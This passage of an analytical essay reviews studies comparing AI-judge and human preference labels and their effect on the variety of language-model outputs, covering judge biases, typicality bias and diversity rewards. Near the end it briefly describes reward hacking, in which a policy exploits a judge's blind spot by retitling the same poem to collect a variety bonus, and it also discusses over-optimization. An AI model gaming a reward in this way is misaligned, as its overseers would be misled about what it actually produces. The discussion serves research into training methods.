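Dubois and colleagues did not measure output variety. In slides for an October 2023 talk, Li wrote that GPT-4 feedback "lacks the variety in human feedback", but this refers to the labels, not to the answers a trained model writes. The experiment showed that random errors can degrade a reward model. It could not show whether varied tastes widen a model's output, because the 25% flips were not based on taste. If tender and comic poems win equally often to begin with, a flipped label is as likely to favor one style as the other.

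The pool of 13 annotators without flips comes closer to varied taste, but the paper gives only its win rates. Its range of preferences was also limited. Apart from the two told to prefer long and short answers respectively, its members differed because they used different models and prompts, not because they represented different groups of people.

The paper reports the average length of the answers, which shows how far training can amplify a modest preference. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 selection raised the average to 565 with human labels and 571 with simulated ones, and best-of-128 raised it to 680 and 705, respectively. Disagreement among people about length did little to slow the increase. But a higher average doesn't show that the answers became more alike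 in length or in ideas.

Over-optimization could affect variety indirectly, through the amount of training a developer chooses to do. With noisy labels, Dubois and colleagues got the best results from best-of-n selection at around 16 candidates. With the single GPT-4 judge, the win rate was still rising at 1,024. The KL divergence from the starting model under best-of-n is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,024. A developer who keeps optimizing for as long as the win rate rises would therefore move the policy much further from its starting point with the consistent judge. That would probably cost more variety, even if both sets of labels expressed exactly the same tastes.

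This is a plausible way for consistent labels to narrow output, but these experiments didn't test it. The effect could also reverse if the developer doesn't stop training in time. In one of Coste and colleagues' examples, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model answered a question about the nearest airport to Seattle by repeating that the airport is a major hub. The output of such an over-optimized model may well be less varied than that of a model trained on clean labels for just as long.

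AlpacaFarm's human labels are also not a fair sample of human taste. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. They used questions on which most of the five student authors had agreed. The test is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, since someone clicking at random would pass only about 2% of the time. But a careful person whose tastes matched the authors' on 60% of such questions would pass about 15% of the time.

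The researchers later dropped another annotator and discarded that person's labels because they matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Random clicking would produce the same result, so carelessness is the most likely reason. Still, removing people for disagreeing with a judge makes the human labels more like the judge's. The screening also conflicts a little with the instructions, which told annotators to use their own aesthetic judgment, for example when preferring one poem to another. A comparison based on these labels may therefore understate how much variety a broader group of people would preserve.

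Measuring the variety of the finished PPO models wouldn't settle the matter either, because they differ in more than their labels. Dubois and colleagues set the strength of the KL penalty, β, to 0.02 for training on human labels and 0.002 for training on simulated ones. The rewards were on different scales, so the effective difference could be much smaller than tenfold. They also stopped the runs at different points. If the human-trained model proved more varied, its stronger penalty could be the reason. This complicates the variety tests that Kirk's group later ran on the released models.

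## What comparisons of human and AI feedback measured

Testing premise 4 requires comparing the variety of output from two models that differ only in who labelled their training pairs. Studies that changed the labeller, such as AlpacaFarm, compared quality instead. The studies that did measure variety changed something other than the labeller.

### Two sets of labels for the same pairs

Lee and colleagues came closest to the comparison needed here. For each of three existing sets of human comparisons, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on a judge model's labels for the same pairs of responses. The judge was a large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the reward models and policies all started from the smallest version.

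Each human label named a winner, but the researchers used the judge's probabilities as soft labels, rounding them to a winner only to check agreement with people. On two of the three tasks, though, the best prompt had the judge reason before answering, which usually pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

People then ranked answers from the trained policies and from the starting model, which had learned only from example answers.

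| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-trained policy beats starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human-trained policy beats starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Judge-trained policy beats human-trained policy | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the two trained policies in this table is statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately, because many answers were equally safe. They called 88% of the judge-trained policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy and 64% for the starting model.

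Lee and colleagues' main results don't include a measure of variety, and win rates don't measure it either. A win rate compares single answers, so a policy that always writes the same good summary can do as well as one that writes a dozen different good ones. If anything, win rates slightly favor the narrower policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer tender poems and 40% prefer comic ones. One policy always writes tender poems, and a second writes tender poems 60% of the time and comic ones 40% of the time. The first policy wins half the time when both write tender poems and 60% of the time when the second writes a comic one, so it wins 54% overall (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6). With 500 comparisons, that result would be hard to distinguish from a tie, even though the first policy has an effective number of 1 and the second has 1.9.

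The researchers also read summaries from both policies and found many of them similar. The human-trained policy sometimes made up plausible details, such as an author's age that the post never mentioned. The judge-trained policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. Repeating a stock ending on unrelated posts would be consistent with a loss of variety across prompts. But the researchers noticed these patterns through informal reading, and a blind ranking of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

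In some runs, they also skipped the reward model and had a small judge score each new answer. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred these summaries to those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels. Direct scoring applies the judge's scoring to everything the policy writes during training, so these runs would be a good place to look for narrowing, but the researchers again compared only win rates.

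Another way to use two sets of labels is to correct the judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start with many judge-labelled pairs and a smaller set of pairs that have both kinds of label. They train on

loss on all judge labels − average of (loss with judge's label − loss with human label),

where the average covers the pairs with both labels, reweighted if their answers came from a different source. Suppose the judge always picks the tender poem and people split 60–40. The judge's two terms cancel on average, which leaves the loss that human labels would have given, including the 60–40 split. In theory, a fairly small human dataset could therefore put people's disagreement back into training.

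The experiments didn't test that use. Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by randomly flipping labels, which makes the simulated judge noisier than the people it replaces. The problem with real AI judges is that they are less noisy than people. The experiments again compared win rates.

### When the gain comes from the teacher

Some of the apparent benefit of training a model on a judge's labels can come from the text the model learned from beforehand. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) separated the judge from the "teacher", the model that writes the example answers for the first round of fine-tuning. Developers at the time often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the judge.

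Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of their prompts, then ran DPO on the other 90% with preference labels from a judge, either GPT-4 or Claude. DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most of the models. But fine-tuning on the judge's answers to all the prompts, without preference labels, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning answers and acted as the judge, its labels added little or nothing.

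This result is strong because the evaluation favored AI feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and decided the win rates. Most of the gain from AI feedback came from GPT-4 being a better model than the teacher.

The win rate also depended heavily on which model was trained. Mistral 7B reached 71% with preference data built from its own answers and 69% with data built from Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45% with its own data and 48% with Mistral's.

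Sharma and colleagues compared how spread out two policies were in a toy problem with 100 possible actions. A policy that imitated a strong teacher was more spread out, and earned more reward on average, than a weak policy trained on preferences with β at 0.1. All the preferences came from one fixed reward, so the toy problem has no equivalent of a divided group of annotators. Sharma and colleagues didn't train on human labels or measure the variety of their language models' text.

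The experiment still shows a problem that can affect comparisons of variety. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model in training, so whenever the judge preferred the teacher's answer, the label also trained the model to write more like the teacher. If the resulting model's output had little variety, the teacher's habits could be the cause.

### Limiting the judge's confidence

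Anthropic's 2022 work on constitutional AI directly limited how confident a judge's labels could be. In the method's second stage, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a model wrote two answers and an AI evaluator picked the better one. The evaluator followed a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and its probabilities for the two answers became a soft label.

When the evaluator reasoned first, those probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Anthropic's researchers considered them overconfident and restricted them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

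The limit severely reduces the judge's effect on reward, to no more than that of a group of people split 60–40. But the judge's labels don't show where people would actually split, because a choice the evaluator was 99% sure of and one it was 65% sure of both become 60%. Training changes the model less everywhere, and a developer who then lowers β to get the usual amount of change would cancel most of the limit's effect.

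The paper reports anecdotally that models trained for too long answered most hostile prompts with stock reassurance, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", but it didn't measure output variety. It also can't isolate the effect of the judge, because the reward model learned from AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues similarly note that the paper never compared the two kinds of feedback directly.

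### Human labels also narrow output

Kirk's group measured variety in models trained on human labels. They started with LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned it to summarize Reddit posts, and trained it further with RLHF on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another.

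RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among outputs for a single post, but reduced it much less across posts. The contradiction score barely changed in either case.

Annotators often disagreed on the labels used to train this model. The 73–77% agreement rate for such pairs is what an 85–15 split on every pair would produce. The policy's output still became less varied, as expected from the earlier calculations and a proof in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025).

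So human disagreement doesn't prevent narrowing, though it might still reduce it. Kirk's group couldn't test this because they had no judge-trained model to compare. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites a study by Murthy and colleagues in which both RLHF and RLAIF made models worse at capturing the range of concepts in human responses. This finding doesn't show which method narrows a model more.

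Further results from Kirk's group suggest that the training method matters independently of the labels. The group used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the starting model. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the starting model's. Selecting by the reward model's scores was therefore not enough to make summaries of different posts alike, so reinforcement learning must have contributed to the similarity among the trained model's summaries.

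They also raised β from 0.01 to 1, expecting that a stronger KL penalty might preserve variety, but variety for a single post fell, and quality generally fell too. The formula for the best policy predicts the opposite, since a strong enough penalty should leave the policy almost unchanged. These runs must therefore have ended far from that optimum. The formula's predictions, including those for tender and comic poems, are only a guide to which way labels push the policy, and a real run may produce something different.

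Kirk's group also applied their variety measures to AlpacaFarm's released models and found no meaningful difference between the model trained on human labels and its starting point. They suspected that the measures were unsuitable, because they work best on outputs of about a sentence and AlpacaFarm's answers were much longer. RLHF also made the answers longer, which can change a variety score by itself. I would give this null result little weight, and it applies only to the model trained on human labels.

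### What the Olmo 3 stages can and can't show

Karouzos and colleagues measured at which stage variety disappears in the two lines of Olmo 3. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. The table shows the change in variety of meaning for a single prompt, as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
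|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

DPO reduced variety far more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, and only the Instruct line's DPO data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. The GPT judgments may explain the larger loss, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

But the Think and Instruct lines differed in many other ways. The Think line used about 200,000 pairs in which the larger model's answer was always preferred. The Instruct line used about 260,000 pairs from the same pool of prompts, with reasoning switched off, and its developers added judged pairs and multi-turn conversations. Nobody measured the effect of each addition. Neither line's DPO data allows a comparison with human labels. Always preferring the larger model's answer is even more consistent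 than using a judge, so if consistency alone caused the damage, the Think line should have shown at least as much of it.

Think also entered DPO with less variety than Instruct, having lost most of its own by imitating the reasoning of just two teacher models. When a model's answers are nearly all alike, the winner and loser in a pair tend to be alike too, which leaves DPO little to change. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in DPO's effect more to this earlier state than to the DPO data. I think they are probably right, though the reason isn't simply that Think had less to lose, since DPO also removed a smaller share of what was left, 11% for Think and 37% for Instruct.

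Other Olmo 3 models skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, with rewards for things like correct math answers and working code. They kept 93% of the original variety on average, but solved only 50–61% of problems on a school math test, compared with 93% for the final Think model. They may have stayed varied partly because training changed them less.

### The nearest thing to a swap

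In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize and measured the variety of its output after training on human labels and after training on model-made ones. They scored variety of meaning as one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same text. After imitating example summaries of Reddit posts, the model scored 0.46. DPO on human labels for Reddit summaries reduced the score to 0.24. With model-made pairs for news articles, the score after DPO and similar methods was 0.07–0.08.

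This result supports premise 4 less strongly than it first appears to, because no judge compared the summaries. The researchers had a larger teacher model write a summary of each news article and labeled it the winner over the summary already in the dataset. The policy had also imitated the teacher's summaries before DPO began. Who wrote the winning text, the subject matter and the source of the labels all changed together.

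The trained model had learned to write like the teacher. Its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football refereeing all began "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author" argued or advised. About 10% of its summaries followed this template, almost exactly the teacher's rate, compared with about 0.2% of the human-written ones.

The training method made a large difference even with the same model-made pairs. Variety was 0.22 after PPO and 0.25 after GRPO, a related reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Both figures were about three times the figure for DPO on those pairs, and close to the figure for DPO on human labels. A researcher who compared a human-labelled DPO model with a judge-labelled PPO model could easily conclude that the labeller made no difference.

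This experiment also shows that win rates can be a very poor measure of lost variety. On news articles, the DPO model trained on human labels for Reddit posts had a win rate of 58%, compared with 79% for the one trained on the teacher's summaries.

Karouzos and colleagues also made teacher-written pairs for the Reddit posts. Those pairs would have removed the change of subject, but the researchers used them to compare win rates.

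### Counting only usable answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted differences between answers only when the answers were good enough, because a model can produce varied output by writing nonsense. This reversed the usual ranking of models by variety.

The researchers asked models for 32 programs on each of 108 loosely specified tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same output on every input, even if their code differed. For 100 story prompts, a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the quality of the stories and how similar they were.

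On these measures, models trained on preferences were more varied than models that had only imitated examples, which were more varied than models with no further training. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more repetitive output, but they were more varied overall because so many more of their programs were valid.

Suppose a model writes 32 poems, of which 10 are usable and all 10 are different. After preference training, 30 of 32 are usable, but they contain only 15 different ideas. Distinct usable poems have risen from 31% to 47% of all the poems, but fallen from 100% to 50% of the usable ones. The trained model is better for someone who wants a long list of ideas, while the original is better for someone who wants two different poems and can put up with the failures.

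If a judge's consistent labels help a model avoid bad answers more reliably than noisy labels do, the model may produce more distinct good answers even as it uses fewer styles.

The measures have weaknesses. The pairwise score for programs treats a working program and a broken one as completely different, so 16 copies of one working program plus 16 broken programs would score 0.52 out of 1, while 32 copies of the working program would score 0. For the stories, a model judge rated quality, which could inflate the scores of any model that had learned to produce what such judges rate highly. Shypula and colleagues grouped the models by training method and not by who gave the labels, so their results can't show whether judge-trained models do better or worse than human-trained ones.

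### A controlled test

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained some models on human labels and others on a judge's labels for the same pairs, then measured the variety of their output. The design would be simple. Every run would start from the same model and use the same prompts and candidate answers, and only the labels would differ.

| Labels | What the run represents |
|---|---|
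| One randomly chosen annotator per pair | Ordinary human feedback |
| Majority of several annotators | Shared human taste with the disagreement removed |
| The same annotator for every pair | A consistent person |
| Judge's winner | Ordinary AI feedback |
| Judge's probabilities | AI feedback that keeps the judge's doubts |

MultiPref's four human labels per pair already provide much of the data, and a model judge could label the same pairs at very little cost. Getting labels from one consistent person would be harder, because at a minute per pair, all 10,000 or so would take about four weeks of full-time work.

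The researchers would have to match how far training moves each model. Reward scales differ, so using the same β for every run wouldn't do this. It would be better to save several versions of each model during training and compare versions at the same KL divergence from the starting model, or at the same quality. Some of these versions should be lightly trained, because the labels can't make a visible difference once every model writes in one style.

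Comparing average variety would also ignore the most useful information in the human labels, which is which prompts people disagree on. In the earlier example of a shared KL target, people split 60–40 on half the prompts and 95–5 on the other half. The table compares a policy trained on their labels with one trained on a judge that is equally confident on every prompt.

| Prompts | Effective number with human labels | Effective number with judge's labels |
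|---|---|---|
| People split 60–40 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| People split 95–5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

The human-trained policy would be more varied than the judge-trained policy on prompts where people disagree and less varied on prompts where they agree. A real run might give different numbers, but this pattern would be hard to explain by anything except the labels. An average over all prompts would hide most of the pattern, and a test set with few contested prompts could make the judge-trained policy look more varied.

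The judge that supplied the labels shouldn't also measure the variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an attempt to make models solve math problems in more varied ways by rewarding them whenever a judge saw different approaches. A separate judge, calibrated against people, found less variety in these models' solutions than in those of models trained only for correct answers. The training judge consistently gave the models it had trained higher variety scores than the separate judge did, though it had given lower scores than the separate judge to models that hadn't trained against it. For poems or stories, people could check the variety scores by sorting a sample of the answers into kinds.

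The answers should also be of similar length, given the trouble Kirk's group had with AlpacaFarm. Researchers should report variety both for all answers and for the usable ones. A set of human-written answers to the same prompts would help too, because Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can be more or less varied than their human target. A drop in variety may therefore bring a model closer to what people write.

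Finally, each kind of label would need several training runs, because a single pair of policies could differ in variety by chance. Coste and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical labels can score the same answer differently. Sampling more answers from each policy would measure a chance difference more precisely but would not remove it.

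## Whether consistency or the judge's particular taste does the narrowing

A model judge that always picks the tender poem is consistent, and it also has a particular taste. According to the argument in four premises, any narrowing comes from the consistency. But the judge's taste determines which way the policy moves. A judge that always picked the riddle, which the starting model seldom writes, would be just as consistent but would move the policy toward riddles.

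### Two tastes, with and without consistency

Suppose again that the starting model's poems are 40% tender, 30% comic, 20% nostalgic and 10% riddles, which gives an effective number of 3.33 styles. For each prompt, a judge sees a few poems sampled from the model and picks one for the training set. A judge with a taste for the familiar picks a poem in whichever sampled style the model writes most often, and a judge with a taste for the unusual picks one in the style the model writes least often. Either judge may follow its taste on every prompt, or follow it on half of them and pick at random on the rest. The table shows the effective number of styles in the resulting training set.

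| Judge | 2 candidates per prompt | 16 candidates per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, likes the familiar | 2.04 | 1.00 |
| Random half the time, likes the familiar | 2.67 | 1.91 |
| Random half the time, likes the unusual | 3.76 | 3.24 |
| Consistent, likes the unusual | 3.66 | 1.44 |

With two candidates, a preference for familiar outputs narrows the range of outputs and a preference for unusual ones widens it, whether or not the judge is consistent. With 16 candidates, a preference for unusual outputs also narrows the range, slightly if the judge picks at random half the time and severely if it is consistent. This happens because the 16 usually include a riddle, which is the unusual kind of output here, and the consistent judge picks a riddle 81% of the time. A fixed preference for unusual outputs therefore adds variety only until those outputs become common. A judge that favored whatever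 had been rare recently would avoid this problem, even if it applied that rule with perfect consistency.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two training methods that favor unusual answers. DivPO keeps answers that are good but rare, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether output gets narrower, because that also depends on what judges like and whether people like the same things.

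### People also lean towards familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human annotators share a typicality bias, a preference for conventional, predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what they can read easily. The paper measures predictability with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not on human preferences. The higher the probability the model gives to each token of an answer, the more typical the answer.

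They tested the idea on HelpSteer, where people rated each answer's correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical became 17–19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating.

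To see what this does to a policy, suppose the reward for an answer is

true quality + α × log(starting probability).

Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a new probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them, and an exponent above 1 makes the common ones more common. With α equal to β, the exponent is 2, and the four styles go from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. The effective number of styles falls from 3.33 to 2.54 even though nobody thinks riddles are worse. A preference for unusual answers makes α negative, and at α = −β the exponent is 0 and all four styles become equally common.

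The measured α can't be substituted directly into this formula, because the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer estimate uses the average log-probability per token. For a poem of 100 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is only 0.0057 per unit of the total log-probability. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, whereas substituting 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

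The bias can still change the mix of styles considerably. Suppose the tokens of tender poems are on average 0.3 nats more predictable than those of comic poems, which is about half a standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs. The reward gap would be 0.17, and at β = 0.1 an even mix of the two styles would become 85% tender. If the two styles were equally predictable token by token, the bias would not change the mix.

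Some of α may also reflect quality. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably easier to predict. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* didn't match answers on quality at all, so it has the same weakness. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and had five base models calculate the probability of each answer. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6–61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, so the tendency to prefer the more probable answer also appears in a model judge's labels.

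Annotators who share a bias of this kind can disagree about almost everything and still push a policy in one direction. Suppose half the annotators prefer tender poems by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and the other half prefer comic poems by 2 points, but everyone adds 0.3 points to the tender poem because it sounds more familiar. The labels split only 53–47, yet at β = 0.1 the policy writes tender poems 78% of the time, because the opposing tastes nearly cancel, leaving the shared bias. If the same bias recurs on wedding toasts and farewell cards, it also reduces variety across prompts. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, since, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

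The researchers call typicality bias a central cause of lost variety, but their main remedy doesn't test that claim. They asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. On poems, this raised a score for variety of meaning from 11.4 to 21.9, with quality almost unchanged, while asking for a list without probabilities raised it to 18.3. The trained models could evidently still write varied poems. But the remedy would presumably have had the same effect if something other than typicality bias had narrowed their usual answers.

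### Model judges and text like their own

If people and model judges favored familiar text equally, replacing people with judges would change little in this respect. Some evidence suggests that judges favor it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts with people's on pairs of chatbot answers. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. Four of the six open models in the main test favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. Most of the judges responded to perplexity in much the same way whether or not they had written the answer.

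The same paper found that GPT-4 favored its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't check whether familiarity explained this preference, because they had no access to GPT-4's perplexities. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, also found that GPT-4 preferred its own text in 59% of comparisons and the alternative in 18%, with the rest ambiguous.

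A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges on the same model's answers. They used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge scored its own answers. The Gemma judge gave Gemma answers 54.3% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 45.9% on average. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The gap didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on the same answers.

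Familiarity again seems to play a part. On average, the judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a same-family answer as to a token of another family's answer. Accounting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%, though this correlation doesn't show that familiarity caused the preference.

These judges were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the winner on 55.4% of pairs, and on 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Gemma still had the largest same-family lift, so an inconsistent judge can have a steady lean. The researchers counted every reversed verdict as a tie, so the true leans may be larger than measured.

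Two other 2026 papers cast doubt on familiarity as the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined only the quarter of answers that each judge found easiest to predict (those with the lowest perplexity). On a programming test, judges still favored their own answers, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no self-preference). On health questions the ratio was only 1.03. A judge's ability to recognize its own answers distinguished these cases better than perplexity did.

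*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that self-preference in blind judging was no longer significant after controlling for quality and each judge's harshness. Telling a judge that an answer was its own or another model's did shift the scores. But the judges in the blind test rated selections, and the design removed any model's characteristic style, which is much of what would make one model's prose more familiar than another's.

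What a policy would learn depends on which explanation is right. A judge that prefers predictable text would push every policy towards conventional answers, while one that prefers its own writing would push a policy towards the judge's style, and only if some of the candidates already had that style. Many of them probably would if the policy came from the same model family as the judge.

### Where judges differ and where they agree

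Two equally consistent judges can train quite different policies. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers had already given their own preferences for these pairs. The study then estimated how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning, holding length and several other features fixed. The table shows the change in that chance, in percentage points, when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

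| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spread of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −2.1 | not significant | not significant | −12.8 |

Like people, all four judges preferred answers with a wide spread of sources, but their preference was about three to four times as strong. The judges differed on the number of citations and on length. Skywork penalized additional citations far more than people did. Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers, while length had little effect on Skywork's judgments. A developer who switched from Qwen to Skywork would therefore expect the policy to produce different kinds of answers, although neither judge is obviously more consistent.

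These tastes also seem hard to change by instruction. At least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same when the prompt included an extra sentence warning against favoring length.

A preference for varied sources concerns variety within one answer, not across answers. A policy could satisfy it by citing the same ten papers in every answer on a topic, as long as it cited them evenly. All four judges also favored answers containing points that the rival answer lacked, more strongly than people did. That preference could also make a policy's answers much the same, by leading it to cover every point every time.

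Several model judges share some tastes that people largely lack. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which has had extra training in working through problems, and the other came from an older or related model without that training. Llama and Qwen judges also scored the stories.

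| Comparison | People preferring the reasoning model | Judges preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, normal effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The 98.3% measures the judges' taste rather than their consistency. A judge could give the same verdict every time it saw a given pair and still prefer the reasoning model in only 30 of the 60 pairs. A judge that always followed the human majority would also be perfectly consistent, but it would lean towards GPT-5 and away from DeepSeek-R1, whereas these judges leaned the same way in both families.

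Two readers agreed on only 52% of overall verdicts. One preferred the reasoning model in 37% of pairs and another in 80%. For six of the seven, the overall choice closely followed at least one specific quality, such as how engaging the story was, so they don't seem to have been careless. Different readers gave weight to different qualities. A policy trained at β = 1 would write in the reasoning model's manner about 55% of the time with the readers' labels and 98% with the judges'.

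The result also shows that judges don't always favor familiar stories. The reasoning models' stories were harder for one of the Llama judges to predict than the other stories were, which is evidence against familiarity as the cause. The judges gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but sentence length can't be the full explanation, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length.

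All five judge setups favored the reasoning model, choosing it in 87–99% of the comparisons they didn't score as ties. But the setups used only three models, two of them versions of Llama, with similar prompts and example ratings, so a wider range of judges might have agreed less. However, Jiang and colleagues found that different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests, so similar tastes among judges wouldn't be surprising.

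*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives another example of judges sharing a habit that people lack. Judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges may have been better at noticing length, but they were also using one cue where people used several. Combining judges can average out tastes that differ between them, but not a taste they all share.

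### When a judge rewards variety itself

If the judge's taste causes the narrowing, an obvious remedy is a judge that favors variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as it learned to solve math problems. For each problem, a larger Qwen model grouped the correct solutions by approach. In the main version, each solution in a group of size n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions with the same approach would receive a total of 2.8 points, while eight with different approaches would receive 8. The other two versions used 1/n and a smoothed form of 1/√n.

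The researchers then counted how many different approaches appeared, on average, among 16 correct solutions to a problem. They did this once with the Qwen judge from training and once with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

| Training | Approaches counted by the training judge | Approaches counted by the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
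| With 1/√n bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| With smoothed bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| With 1/n bonus | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the 1/√n bonus, variety fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the outside judge. By the outside judge's count, all three bonuses did worse than no bonus. Three training runs without a bonus averaged 1.71 approaches with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs. The experiment used only one small model, and larger ones might behave differently.

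A fixed judge never measures difference quite as we do, so it can give this reward to a policy that hasn't become more varied. Suppose a judge counts the styles in a batch of birthday poems but relies too much on titles. The policy could write the same tender poem eight times and call one copy "A Silly Ode", another "A Riddle for You", and so on. Training reinforces whatever earned the bonus, and new titles are easier to produce than new kinds of poem.

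Consistency does matter. If the judge made its mistakes at random, a misleading title that worked once would probably fail the next time, and the policy would have nothing dependable to learn. When the judge repeats the same mistake, the policy is rewarded each time it exploits it. Consistency thus gives the policy a stable target, and the judge's taste, including its blind spots, determines what that target is.

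The same thing can happen when a simple formula replaces the judge. The math researchers also tested a method that rewarded solutions for using different wording. Its score for different wording rose late in training, but 81% of the rise came from greater wording differences between solutions that used the same approach.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found a similar problem without any training. Models give many fictional characters the same few names, such as Elara and Elias. When the researchers banned the common names, other names became overused, and real names became less than half as common. A rule that kept a running count of names across stories worked much better. Combined with a prompt that asked for several sets of names at once, it cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, raising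 the effective number of names from about 14 to 250. The prompt produced most of that gain, but the running count kept new names from becoming overused.

The math experiment also gives a reason not to measure variety with the judge that supplied the rewards. By that judge's count, the 1/√n bonus made almost no difference. The outside judge is more trustworthy, since it agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs when deciding whether two solutions used the same approach, while pairs of people agreed on 80%. But an outside judge helps only if it doesn't miss the same things as the training judge. For example, a second judge that also rates reasoning models' prose highly might well miss that every story had begun to sound like a reasoning model's writing.

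## Whether varied judges restore varied output

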